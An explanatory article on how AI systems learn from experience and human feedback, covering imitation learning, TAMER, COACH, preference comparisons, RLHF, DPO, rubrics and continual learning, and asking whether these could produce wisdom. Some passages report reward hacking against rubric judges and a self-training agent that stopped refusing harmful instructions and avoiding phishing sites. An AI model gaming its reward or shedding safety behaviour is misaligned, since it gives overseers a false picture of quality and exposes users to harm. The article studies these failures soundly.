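# Learning from experience and human feedback: can it make AI systems wiser?

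## What would it mean for a machine to grow wiser through experience?

In artificial intelligence (AI), learning from experience means that a system improves by acting, receiving feedback and changing how it acts next time. Feedback is any signal from people or the world about how an action turned out, such as a user's complaint or a program crashing. A correction is feedback that also indicates what the system should have done instead. Developers have long used both to make systems more competent, meaning that the systems succeed more often at tasks whose success someone can check. It is less clear that the same process can make a system wise. Wisdom involves dealing with problems that have no calculable best answer and knowing the limits of one's own judgement when facing them. Many people acquire little of it even over long careers.

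### From the child machine to the deployed learner

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) put forward the idea of a machine that learns from experience in the closing section of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, his paper on whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. He guessed that a program that could pass would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people would need some fifty years to write it, even if they discarded nothing. He therefore suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He supposed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Evolution works in a similar way, but an experimenter who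 could trace a weakness to its cause could choose the next change instead of waiting for a lucky one.

Turing defined reward and punishment mechanically, without requiring the machine to feel anything. Events shortly before a punishment signal become less likely to recur, and events that lead up to a reward signal become more likely to. He reported that he had taught one such machine a few things, but by methods too unorthodox for him to count the experiment a success. He also saw that a teacher can convey little this way, because the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before finishing. The teacher needs another channel, such as a language in which to give orders. Chatbot users face the same limit today,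 since a thumbs-down gives the developer far less information than a sentence explaining what was wrong with the answer.

Turing expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside the pupil, and he described the learner as searching for a way of behaving that "will satisfy the teacher (or some other criterion)". Both remarks have aged particularly well. Much of the subject's difficulty comes from the difference between satisfying the teacher and meeting some other criterion, since behaviour that satisfies a teacher is not necessarily correct or prudent.

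Seventy-five years later, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and then Safe Superintelligence, described another young pupil in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, titled *Ilya Sutskever*. He argued that the term "artificial general intelligence", together with the success of pre-training (the stage in which a language model learns from an enormous body of text), had led people to picture a finished mind that can already do everything. Human beings don't meet that standard, because they lack most knowledge and learn what they need as they go. Sutskever instead imagined a "superintelligent 15-year-old", eager but short of knowledge, whose makers send it out to become a programmer or a doctor. Its release would include a period of trial and error. Patel added that copies of one system could learn different jobs at the same time and pool the results, which has no human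 counterpart.

Nobody had built such a system. In the same conversation Sutskever said that existing models generalise "dramatically worse than people", and he gave the example of teenagers, who learn to drive in about ten hours, largely by sensing for themselves how badly they are doing. He had ideas about how to give machines a similar ability but would not discuss them. His pupil and Turing's differ in more than age, because Turing wanted one simple enough for a programmer to write by hand, whereas Sutskever's would already be an exceptional learner when released and would mainly lack knowledge of the job.

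### How a lesson is learned, and where it is kept

A system's policy is its rule for choosing what to do or say in a given situation. In the basic learning cycle, the policy selects an action, the system receives feedback on it, and an update changes the policy so that it would choose somewhat differently in a similar situation. Turing noticed an apparent paradox here. If a machine's rules fully determine how it will react to anything, how can those rules change? He replied that learning changes only rules "of a rather less pretentious kind", and suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. In current terms, learning changes the policy but not the procedure for updating it.

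Reinforcement learning (training by reward) can be a coarse way to learn from experience, as Sutskever describes it. Developers give a model a problem, and the model takes thousands of steps, perhaps hundreds of thousands, to produce a solution. A grader scores the solution, and the training procedure applies that score to every step. In this simple form, the model learns nothing until the attempt is over, and a sensible step in a failed attempt gets the same low score as the step that ruined it. One remedy is a value function, which estimates partway through an attempt how well it is going, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong without playing on to checkmate. Sutskever thought that value functions would make learning faster, but doubted that they would make anything possible that wasn't already.

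After an update, the lesson can be stored in a language model's weights or in a written note. The weights are the very large set of numbers that determine the model's output for a given input. A lesson stored there applies in every later conversation without a reminder, but it is hard to find because no one can simply read off which numbers hold it. Changing the numbers to add one lesson can also disturb others. Saving the lesson as a note leaves the weights unchanged. The system later loads the note into its context window, the text available to the model while it composes its output. A person can inspect, amend or delete a note, but the note has no effect unless it is in the context window when it is needed.

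Suppose a user tells a scheduling assistant that she never takes meetings on Fridays. A saved note can change how the assistant schedules her meetings from the next morning, but it affects only her. If the developer trains the model's weights on thousands of similar complaints, the model may acquire a broader habit, such as asking about people's working days before booking anything. In his notebook comparison, Turing called mechanism and writing "almost synonymous", but a written note and a change to the weights are quite different for the people who have to supervise a language model.

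Neither kind of storage guarantees that the system will use what it has stored. Sutskever described a familiar episode from programming with AI. The user points out a bug, and the model agrees but introduces a second bug while fixing it. When the user points out the second bug, the model brings back the first, even though both corrections are in the conversation. Sutskever offered some guesses about the cause but said he was not sure.

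### Competence, approval and wisdom

When someone says that a system gets better with experience, "better" can mean different things. For example, a woman might ask a financial adviser whether to put her redundancy payment into her brother's restaurant. Parts of her question have checkable answers, such as how much tax she will owe or how long her savings would last if the restaurant paid her nothing. An adviser who consistently gets these right is competent. Pleasing the client is a separate matter, and an adviser can do that quite easily by praising the brother's cooking.

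The rest of her question calls for wisdom. Calculation can't settle how to weigh loyalty to her brother against security in old age, and nobody knows whether the restaurant will survive its second winter. A wise adviser tells her that he does not know. He might ask how losing the money would affect her relationship with her brother, and he might refer her to someone who understands the local restaurant trade. She may well be less satisfied than if he had confidently said yes.

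These qualities often occur together, which is one reason people confuse them, but the evidence for each is different. The client can rate the meeting the same afternoon. The true outcome, meaning what the advice achieved whether or not anyone noticed, may take ten years to emerge, and by then the adviser may have lost touch with her. Even a complete record of outcomes would not show whether the adviser was wise, because reckless investments sometimes succeed and careful ones sometimes fail. To judge that, one would have to look at how he reached his advice.

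### Wisdom as the handling of intractable problems

How a person reasons is also central to *Imagining and building wise machines* (2026), an opinion article by Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, a group of eleven psychologists and computer scientists. They ask what human wisdom consists of and what a machine version would need. They define wisdom as a set of abilities for solving intractable problems, which do not yield to analytic techniques such as optimisation. "If we lived in a textbook, we would not need wisdom", they write. The following table lists several ways problems can resist analysis, with everyday examples.

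| Source of difficulty | What stands in the way | A case |
|---|---|---|
| Incommensurable values | The goals share no common scale | A fair division of money against peace between siblings |
| Transformative outcome | The result changes what the person wants | Becoming a parent |
| Radical uncertainty | No one can list the possible outcomes | The ways in which an election campaign might collapse |
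| Chaos | Tiny differences at the start grow large | The weather on a given day next season |
| Nonstationarity | The underlying process keeps changing | A market under new regulations |
| Out of distribution | The situation lies far beyond past experience | A patient unlike any the doctor has treated |
| Computational explosion | The best answer would take infeasible resources to find | Perfect play in chess |

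On this account, people deal with such problems using two kinds of strategy. An object-level strategy produces a candidate answer. It may be a heuristic (a rule of thumb that uses only a little of the available information), a story or analogy built from past experience, or a formal procedure such as the risk score that a cardiologist calculates for a patient. Most adults have many of these strategies, which creates difficulty because they give conflicting answers. For example, "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both reasonable advice, but they recommend opposite things.

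Metacognition, the monitoring and steering of one's own thinking, has to manage the disagreement. Johnson and colleagues describe three functions of metacognition and illustrate each with an invented character. The first is to seek the inputs that a strategy needs. Ron, a political consultant who imagines how his candidate might lose, must check whether he has the relevant facts for his scenarios. The second is to resolve conflicts between strategies. Daphne, an eminent cardiologist, must choose between trusting her own judgement and trusting a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better. The third is to check for outcomes that make no sense. Willa, whose children are quarrelling about money, would normally urge them to compromise and protect the relationship, but she would question that advice if one child were exploiting the other.

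Daphne's case shows how the skill can be divided into smaller ones. She first recognises that she does not understand the symptoms (intellectual humility), then calls her colleague (perspective seeking). She considers whether something unusual about this patient makes her colleague's knowledge less relevant (context adaptability), and finally adopts his view (epistemic deference). An adviser who always deferred would skip the third step, and would be no wiser than one who never asked. The article adds two further skills, imagining different ways a situation could unfold and balancing the interests of people who disagree, and calls the whole set perspectival metacognition. It distinguishes this from the checking a student does in an arithmetic test, where there is a right answer and the student only has to judge whether they have reached it.

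The framework rests on research into human wisdom and on an analogy from people to machines. It does not report an experiment in which a machine became wise, and its authors doubt that experience alone would be enough to train metacognition. They also think it risky to tie AI to people's current values. But the framework describes wisdom specifically enough that one can look for it in a system, for example by checking whether the system noticed a missing fact or changed strategy when its usual one produced an absurd result.

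This account leaves out concern for others and for the common good, which Johnson and colleagues acknowledge is central to most models of wisdom. In Balance Theory, wise people use their knowledge toward the common good, weighing their own interests against those of other people and of society, over both the short and the long term. A gifted swindler may know the limits of his knowledge, study his victims' points of view, and check carefully that his plan is working. He has much of the metacognition, but he would not be wise under a theory that requires him to care what happens to his victims.

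The article partly answers this by arguing that serving the common good may be the most effective course, even for someone self-interested, when people deal with the same partners repeatedly or when their reputation matters to others. It also cites evidence that people with wise metacognition tend to be more cooperative. However, the first argument doesn't apply to a swindler who avoids both conditions by moving from town to town. The evidence about cooperation comes from humans, who generally already have some concern for others. It is therefore safer to treat concern for others as a separate requirement than to assume that it will accompany good metacognition.

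### When experience improves human judgement

Whether practice can build any of these abilities depends on the kind of practice. Kahneman and Klein approached this question from opposite sides in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Gary Klein had studied the commanders of firefighting companies, who under pressure usually thought of a single course of action and usually needed no other. Daniel Kahneman, when he was young, had interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he knew each candidate and could predict how the man would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he still felt just as certain about each candidate. He named this the illusion of validity. His experience is discouraging for anyone who hopes that feedback will correct mistaken judgment, because he did receive feedback.

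The two psychologists found that they agreed on most of what mattered. They held that skilled intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up information from memory. This works only if the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues and the person has an adequate opportunity to learn them, through prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Larrick and Feiler connect these two conditions in *Expertise in Decision Making*, pointing out that experience can supply accurate feedback only where the task is predictable.

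Chess players have both stable rules and quick, clear feedback. The opponent's reply soon exposes a blunder, and nobody disputes the result. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that a strong player learns to recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns immediately, over about a decade of serious play. Long-range political forecasters have neither advantage. Kahneman and Klein describe a study by Philip Tetlock in which highly educated specialists were no better at long-term political prediction than untrained newspaper readers. They blame the environment rather than the experts. They observe that the twentieth century would have been very different if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and that no one can say how. A forecaster who is wrong about the next thirty years also finds out too late to get much practice.

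A regular environment can still be uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but skill shows over time because the odds are stable. Expertise can also vary within a profession. Kahneman and Klein report that nurses, physicians and auditors are expert at some of their tasks and poor at others, which they call fractionated expertise. A financial analyst may be a good judge of a firm's commercial prospects but have no skill in judging whether its shares are underpriced. He gets plenty of feedback on the firm's progress, which can leave him overconfident about the shares, so his confidence is a poor guide to which kind of question he is answering.

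The same article contains a more hopeful observation, that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically resist requests for judgements outside their competence. Klein attributes this to their professions' standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for errors. If he is right, good feedback can teach people the limits of their skill as well as improve it, and knowing those limits is part of wisdom by almost any definition.

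Machines do not share all the limits of human learners. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgements with those of simple statistical procedures. The procedures did better in 63 studies and the experts in 8, with no difference in 65. The advantage appeared mainly in noisy situations, where a statistical rule can pick up weak cues and, unlike a person, apply them the same way every time. The procedures were still often wrong, and consistency does not help where an environment contains no valid cues, as with the long-range forecasts.

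Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, distinguish the setting in which a learner acquires information from the setting in which the learner applies it. They call the learning environment kind when the two match closely and wicked when they do not. A doctor who has trained only on hospital patients, for example, may see serious illness everywhere when she moves to a village practice, even though what she learned was accurate in the hospital. The distinction applies equally well to machines and people. Hogarth and colleagues add that people judge probabilities better when someone structures the environment to be kind.

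Robin Hogarth also distinguishes domains by the quality of their feedback. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a wicked game*, a post on a teaching blog, relays his example of a meteorologist, who promptly learns how accurate each forecast was, and contrasts her domain with that of an emergency room physician. In this usage, a domain is wicked when feedback is absent or biased. Without feedback a learner fails to improve, but misleading feedback can make him both worse and more confident with practice.

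This makes it harder to hope that a machine could grow wiser on the job, because several of the intractable problems in the table fail Kahneman and Klein's conditions almost by definition. Cues stop being reliable when the underlying process keeps changing, and no result can show unequivocally that a choice was right when values have no common scale. But chess players learn a great deal even though perfect play is beyond calculation, so the lack of a calculable answer does not by itself rule out learning from experience. Most work lies somewhere in between. Sutskever's fifteen-year-old, working as a programmer, would find out within minutes whether its code ran, but perhaps only years later whether anyone else could maintain it. As an emergency room doctor, it would see at once whether the bleeding had stopped, but might never learn what happened to the patients it sent home.

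## How does a person's feedback become a change in behaviour?

To learn from feedback, a machine needs a procedure that turns what a person did or said into numbers and uses them to adjust the policy. This is true even when the feedback is as quick and clear as a chess opponent's reply. A person can show the system what to do, score what it did, choose between two of its attempts, or explain in words what was wrong. Each form of feedback captures only part of the person's judgement, so the developer's choice of form limits what the system can learn.

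### Showing the system what to do

In imitation learning, a person performs the task and the system copies them, so nobody has to define a reward or explain anything. For example, a driver might steer a car while a computer records each camera image and the position of the steering wheel. Training then adjusts the policy to predict the driver's steering from the image as accurately as possible.

Problems start when a program that has learned from a human driver begins to steer for itself. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that most statistical learning assumes that a prediction has no effect on the next example. A program that mislabels one photograph still receives the next photograph from the same collection. Steering, however, determines what the camera sees next. If the program drifts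 slightly towards the verge, it sees the road from an angle that the driver never recorded, because the driver never drifted. It is more likely to steer badly there, and so it drifts further.

The damage has a mathematical bound. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the learner departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations the expert visited. The learner's expected total penalty then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, the bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100, which rules out nothing because the total penalty over 100 steps cannot exceed 100 anyway. Actual results may be better than this and still be poor. If a single mistake put the learner off course for good, it would act wrongly in about 37 of the 100 steps on average, compared with one if mistakes had no effect on later inputs.

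More recordings of good driving don't help much, because they contain few examples of recovering from a mistake. Ross and colleagues therefore propose DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm that lets the learner make its own mistakes. The expert first demonstrates the task, and the learner trains on the recording. Then the learner drives, and for each situation it gets into, the expert supplies the action they would have taken. The algorithm adds these corrections to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the cycle.

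With enough rounds, the bound falls to uTε, plus a constant that does not grow with the length of the task. Here ε is the error rate in the situations the learner reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover from any mistake in one step, u is 1, and a 1% error rate over 100 steps gives 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1. If recovery takes five steps, the bound is 5. But if the expert cannot repair the mistake, u may be as large as T, which brings the bound back to 100. Corrections of this kind therefore improve the guarantee a great deal when mistakes can be repaired, but not when no one can undo the decision, such as putting one's savings into a restaurant that then fails.

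Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. A human expert supplied the steering, and each round of training added one lap, or about 1,000 data points. Plain imitation did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds of training, and never fell off after fifteen. In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, the plain imitator often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one and so never showed what to do when pressed up against it.

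A demonstration does not convey how bad the alternatives are. A learner that only counts how often it departs from the expert treats a clumsy turn and a fatal one as equal errors. Imitation also requires someone who can do the task. With DAgger, the expert must also say what they would do in situations that the learner got into and the expert would normally avoid.

### Scoring what the system did

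Many people who can't fly a helicopter can tell when one is flying badly. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) built a framework for such trainers called TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"). A person watches the system act and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The system uses these presses to build a model that predicts how this trainer would score each available action in the current situation. When a new score arrives, the system compares it with the prediction and adjusts the model to reduce the error. It then takes the action with the highest predicted score. If the trainer presses nothing, the model doesn't change, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

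Most reinforcement learning systems try to maximise the sum of present and future rewards, but TAMER tries to maximise only the next score from its trainer. This makes sense if the trainer has already thought about the consequences, as a Tetris player does when judging how much room a piece leaves for later ones. It also limits the system to its trainer's foresight.

People need at least 0.2 seconds to react, and by then a fast system has started another action. TAMER therefore divides each score among recent actions, according to how likely it is that the trainer was responding to each one. In one test task, Mountain Car, a simulated car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Actions followed one another about every 0.15 seconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer's key press lagged by 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, with every delay in that range equally likely. If a press comes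 just as an action ends, that action gets none of the score. The action before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

Nine people trained Tetris players this way, and at least a quarter of them could not program. By the third game their systems cleared about 66 lines per game, while the other methods in the comparison cleared five at most. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the play any further. A genetic algorithm, which selects and recombines successful players without a human teacher, learned nothing in its first 500 games but eventually cleared 586,103 lines.

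Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as a learner improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found evidence for this when they had online workers train a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain squares. The workers scored every step on a scale from −50 to 50, labelled from a mild electric shock to treats. The dog actually followed a script, in which it behaved badly, passably or well for two rounds, depending on the worker's group, and then took the same passable route in the third. Workers whose dog had behaved badly gave the first step of that route a mean score of +9.8, compared with −18.3 from those whose dog had behaved passably and −10.8 from those whose dog had behaved well. The last two groups both differed reliably from the first, but not from each other. People seem to have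 been scoring the dog's improvement as well as the step itself.

This causes problems for a learner that treats a score as a fixed property of an action. MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats the score as an estimate of the action's advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the value of the learner's usual behaviour in that situation. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 5 and 10. If the learner nearly always takes the action worth 1, the action worth 5 has an advantage of about +4 and deserves praise. Once the learner nearly always takes the action worth 10, that advantage falls to about −5 and the same action deserves a scolding.

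COACH uses the score to update the policy directly. A positive score makes the recent action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, and the size of the change depends on the size of the score. As a good action becomes habitual, its advantage shrinks towards zero, so the trainer can gradually stop praising it without the agent unlearning it.

One of the researchers used COACH to train a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. It learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in less than two minutes. TAMER learned only the three simpler behaviours and tended to forget. In one scenario, the trainer gave a robot running TAMER many rapid rewards for staying still when it saw a ball, and later a single reward for staying still when a second object was also in view. The single reward was smaller than the total the model had learned to predict, so the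 model lowered its prediction for staying still. Moving forward then had the highest predicted score, and the robot moved off. Because there was only one expert trainer, this was a demonstration rather than a controlled trial, but it shows how praise can weaken a behaviour when a system treats the size of a reward as a measurement.

Other researchers later adapted both methods to deep neural networks. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended TAMER, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH, with trials in Minecraft. A low score still does not show which action would have been better, and the trainer still has to watch closely and use the scale in a way the learner can interpret.

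### Choosing between two attempts

People find it much easier to be consistent when they compare two attempts than when they score each one, according to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Training still needs numbers, however. Researchers usually obtain them from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that every attempt has a hidden reward r, and that the probability of a person preferring attempt A to attempt B is:

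P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))], so only the gap between the two rewards matters. If people prefer A 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1, so the exponential of the gap is 3 and the gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. A gap of zero means an even split, and a gap of about 2.20 means a 90% preference for A. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

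The predictions depend only on the gaps between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward would change none of them. A gap of 1.10 may separate two excellent answers or two terrible ones. It may also mean that three people in four firmly prefer A, or that everyone hesitates and picks A three times in four.

A reward model is a neural network that takes in an attempt and outputs one number, its estimate of r. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss −ln P, where P is the probability it assigned to the person's choice. If the network scores both attempts equally, the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.29 if it scores the chosen attempt 1.10 higher than the other, and rises to 1.39 if it scores it 1.10 lower. After training on many comparisons, the network can score attempts that no person has seen, which matters because a policy may need far more practice than anyone could watch.

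Christiano and colleagues ran three processes side by side. The policy acted and learned to raise the reward predicted by a reward model. People compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behaviour, typically taking three to five seconds per pair. The reward model trained on their choices. On simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The system never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than a comparable learner with access to the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. It is unclear how anyone would write a reward for backflips by hand, but the researchers taught a simulated hopping robot to do them with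 900 comparisons, in less than an hour.

The comparisons had to continue throughout training. When the researchers collected them only at the start, the policy moved on to behaviour that the reward model had not been trained on. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless rallies. Plain imitation fails similarly, because the learner reaches situations that the human demonstrations did not cover.

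### From a reward model to a new policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies this approach to language models, where an attempt is an answer y to a prompt x. In the standard form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, training tries to maximise:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, π₀. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over the answers that the current policy π produces. β sets how heavily the penalty counts. The penalty is included because the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those people have judged. Without the penalty, the policy might also settle on a few high-scoring answers.

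The policy that maximises this objective has an exact formula:

π′(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting policy gives answer A 10% of the time and answer B 90% of the time, and A's reward is higher by 1.10. With β at 1, training multiplies the odds of A by 3, so its share rises to 25%. With β at 0.5, it multiplies them by 9, and the share rises to 50%. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by about 59,000, and the policy gives A practically every time, even though a quarter of people preferred B. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward, so in this formula RLHF only redistributes probability among answers the model could already give.

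Developers can't use the formula directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. Early RLHF systems mostly used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples answers, scores them and improves the policy, keeping each step small. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics behind the method, notes that sampling answers and estimating a value function alongside the policy both take a lot of computation.

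Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula so that the reward equals β · ln[π′(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so that term cancels. A developer can therefore train the policy directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the weights), this method did as well as existing ones or better.

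Before that, OpenAI had used RLHF to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe the procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors, who first demonstrated good answers to around 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons and is much quicker than asking for each comparison separately. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons, then used it to train the language model on 31,000 prompts without anyone judging the answers.

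Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the equally large GPT-3 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth as many parameters as GPT-3. On tasks that called for using only the supplied text, the rate of made-up information fell from 41% to 21%. The 85% figure measures how much contractors liked the answers. The drop in made-up information is closer to a gain in competence, but neither result measures wisdom.

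The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some groups of contractors predicted another group's choices with about 70% accuracy. The contractors also had to guess from the prompt alone what a customer wanted. They put helpfulness first when judging answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the result reflects the stated preferences of a particular group of people, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than human values in general.

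### Combining human, AI and checkable feedback

Human preference is now one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes it from verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check, and from rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an AI judge applies. A check can be as simple as comparing an answer with a known solution, and typically gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. The RLHF objective and its optimum keep the same form with such a reward, as *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) sets out. At the optimum, the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of exp(1/β). With β at 0.5, a model that solved a problem 20% of the time would then solve it about 65% of the time.

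GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the group average. If one of four answers succeeds, the average is 0.25. In the simplest version, the successful answer gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. The group average replaces the trainer's impression of how the learner usually behaved, which COACH relied on. But GRPO is coarse in the way Sutskever described, because it gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer the same advantage, as *PaperGym* (2026) points out.

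Rubrics extend training to tasks where no program can check the answer. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses them to train systems that write research reports. An AI judge scores each report on each criterion, and the rubric reward is the weighted average of those scores. If three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and a report fully meets the first and third but scores zero on the second, its rubric reward is (3 + 1) / 6, or about 0.67. The full reward adds smaller terms for following the required format, supporting claims with citations and making enough use of search.

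Mixed rewards of this kind suit general-purpose models because each source makes up for some of the others' weaknesses. Preference models apply to almost any task but are hard to inspect, while automatic checks are reliable but need an outcome that a program can verify. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) makes this comparison and cites technical reports from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Xiaomi as evidence that rubrics, AI judgements and program checks all matter in large-scale training. With checks and rubrics, people spend less effort judging individual answers, and more of their influence comes from deciding what to check and what the rubrics should include.

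A rubric for financial advice could include the criterion "admits what it does not know", which is part of wisdom. But the policy learns only to satisfy the judge on that criterion, and a stock disclaimer might be enough. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a mismatch of this general kind: judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original.

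### Explaining in words

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, and a complete ranking of nine answers carries about 18 bits. A sentence can carry much more. Someone who writes "The treaty is from 1648, and my pupils won't need the second half" corrects the date and also tells the system who will read the answer and what to cut.

A training procedure can use a score directly because it is a number, but a comment has to be converted first. In 2009 Knox and Stone acknowledged how informative advice in words was, but computers could not understand ordinary language well enough to use it. Many advice-taking systems required the trainer to write in a programming or scripting language. Large language models have largely removed that obstacle. Knox and Stone also observed that a trainer may know that a performance was poor without being able to say why, a problem that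 better language models do not solve.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes one way to update a model using a person's comment. The model receives the original prompt, its first answer and the comment, and writes several revised answers. A scoring function picks the revision that best takes the comment into account. The developers then fine-tune the model (train it further) to produce the chosen revision from the prompt alone. The comment isn't included in this last step, so the comment's reasons can affect the weights only through how they changed the chosen revision.

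Turning a comment into a change in behaviour depends on the model understanding the comment. In a test that asked models to remove offensive words from a sentence, the largest version of GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and the smallest 1%. Those models are long out of date, but even a capable model can misjudge how broadly a comment applies. "Too long" may apply to one answer, to everything this user asks for, or to the model's answers in general. A numerical rating of one answer is ambiguous in the same way, but a developer who trains on a misread comment may teach the model the wrong lesson quite thoroughly.

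Self-distillation keeps more of the detail in the feedback. One copy of the model acts as a teacher and sees extra information, such as the correct answer, while another acts as a student and sees only the problem. The student writes an attempt, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. The student therefore gets feedback on every token instead of one score for the whole attempt. A user's follow-up message could serve as the extra information. However, this information can leak into the student's training, a risk that *PaperGym* notes for teachers that see a rubric. The student might learn to write as though it had read a document that it will not have when it is deployed. Developers typically respond by masking or filtering parts of the teacher's signal.

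In all four forms, people can pass on only what they noticed. If a person approves an answer and never finds out that it led to a bad decision, the update strengthens that answer just as it would a good one.

| Form | What the person does | What the system computes | What the signal cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Performs the task, or supplies the right action in situations the learner reaches | A policy that predicts the person's action | How bad the alternatives are, or how to do what no person can do |
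| Evaluative score | Approves or disapproves of actions as they happen | A prediction of the next score (TAMER) or a direct change to the policy (COACH) | Which action would have been better |
| Comparison | Picks the better of two attempts, or ranks several | A reward model, then a policy that scores well without moving too far from its start; or the policy directly | Whether either attempt was good, and why one was better |
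| Correction or comment in words | Says what was wrong and what to do instead | Revised answers to train on, or a token-by-token target from a copy that sees extra information | Faults the person senses but cannot explain, and often how widely the comment applies |

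## How do systems learn from their users after release?

Most released language models do not learn from the people who use them. The developer trains and tests a version, then leaves its weights unchanged until the next version replaces it. A user's correction stays in the context window, where it can improve the rest of that conversation but not the next one. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) regard this as a waste, because developers typically discard follow-up messages, which often show that an answer was wrong or ignored an instruction. Continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after release without losing earlier skills, would use these messages. Developers can attempt it by updating the weights, or by leaving them fixed and giving the system notes to read.

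### Why developers freeze the weights

One reason is forgetting, in which training on new examples damages skills the model already has. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, simply to imitate the answers in a set of logged conversations. Its score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, fell from 81.9 to 73.2, and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 58.1 to 51.2. Some of the logged answers came from weaker models, so forgetting may account for only part of the loss.

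Safety training can fade in the same way. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) examined a system that operates a computer and had trained itself on tasks built around its recent failures. It had refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites before this training, but no longer did so afterwards. Other models in the study became less safe even though the data they generated to train themselves contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate. None of these systems was learning from users, but training on users' messages changes the same weights.

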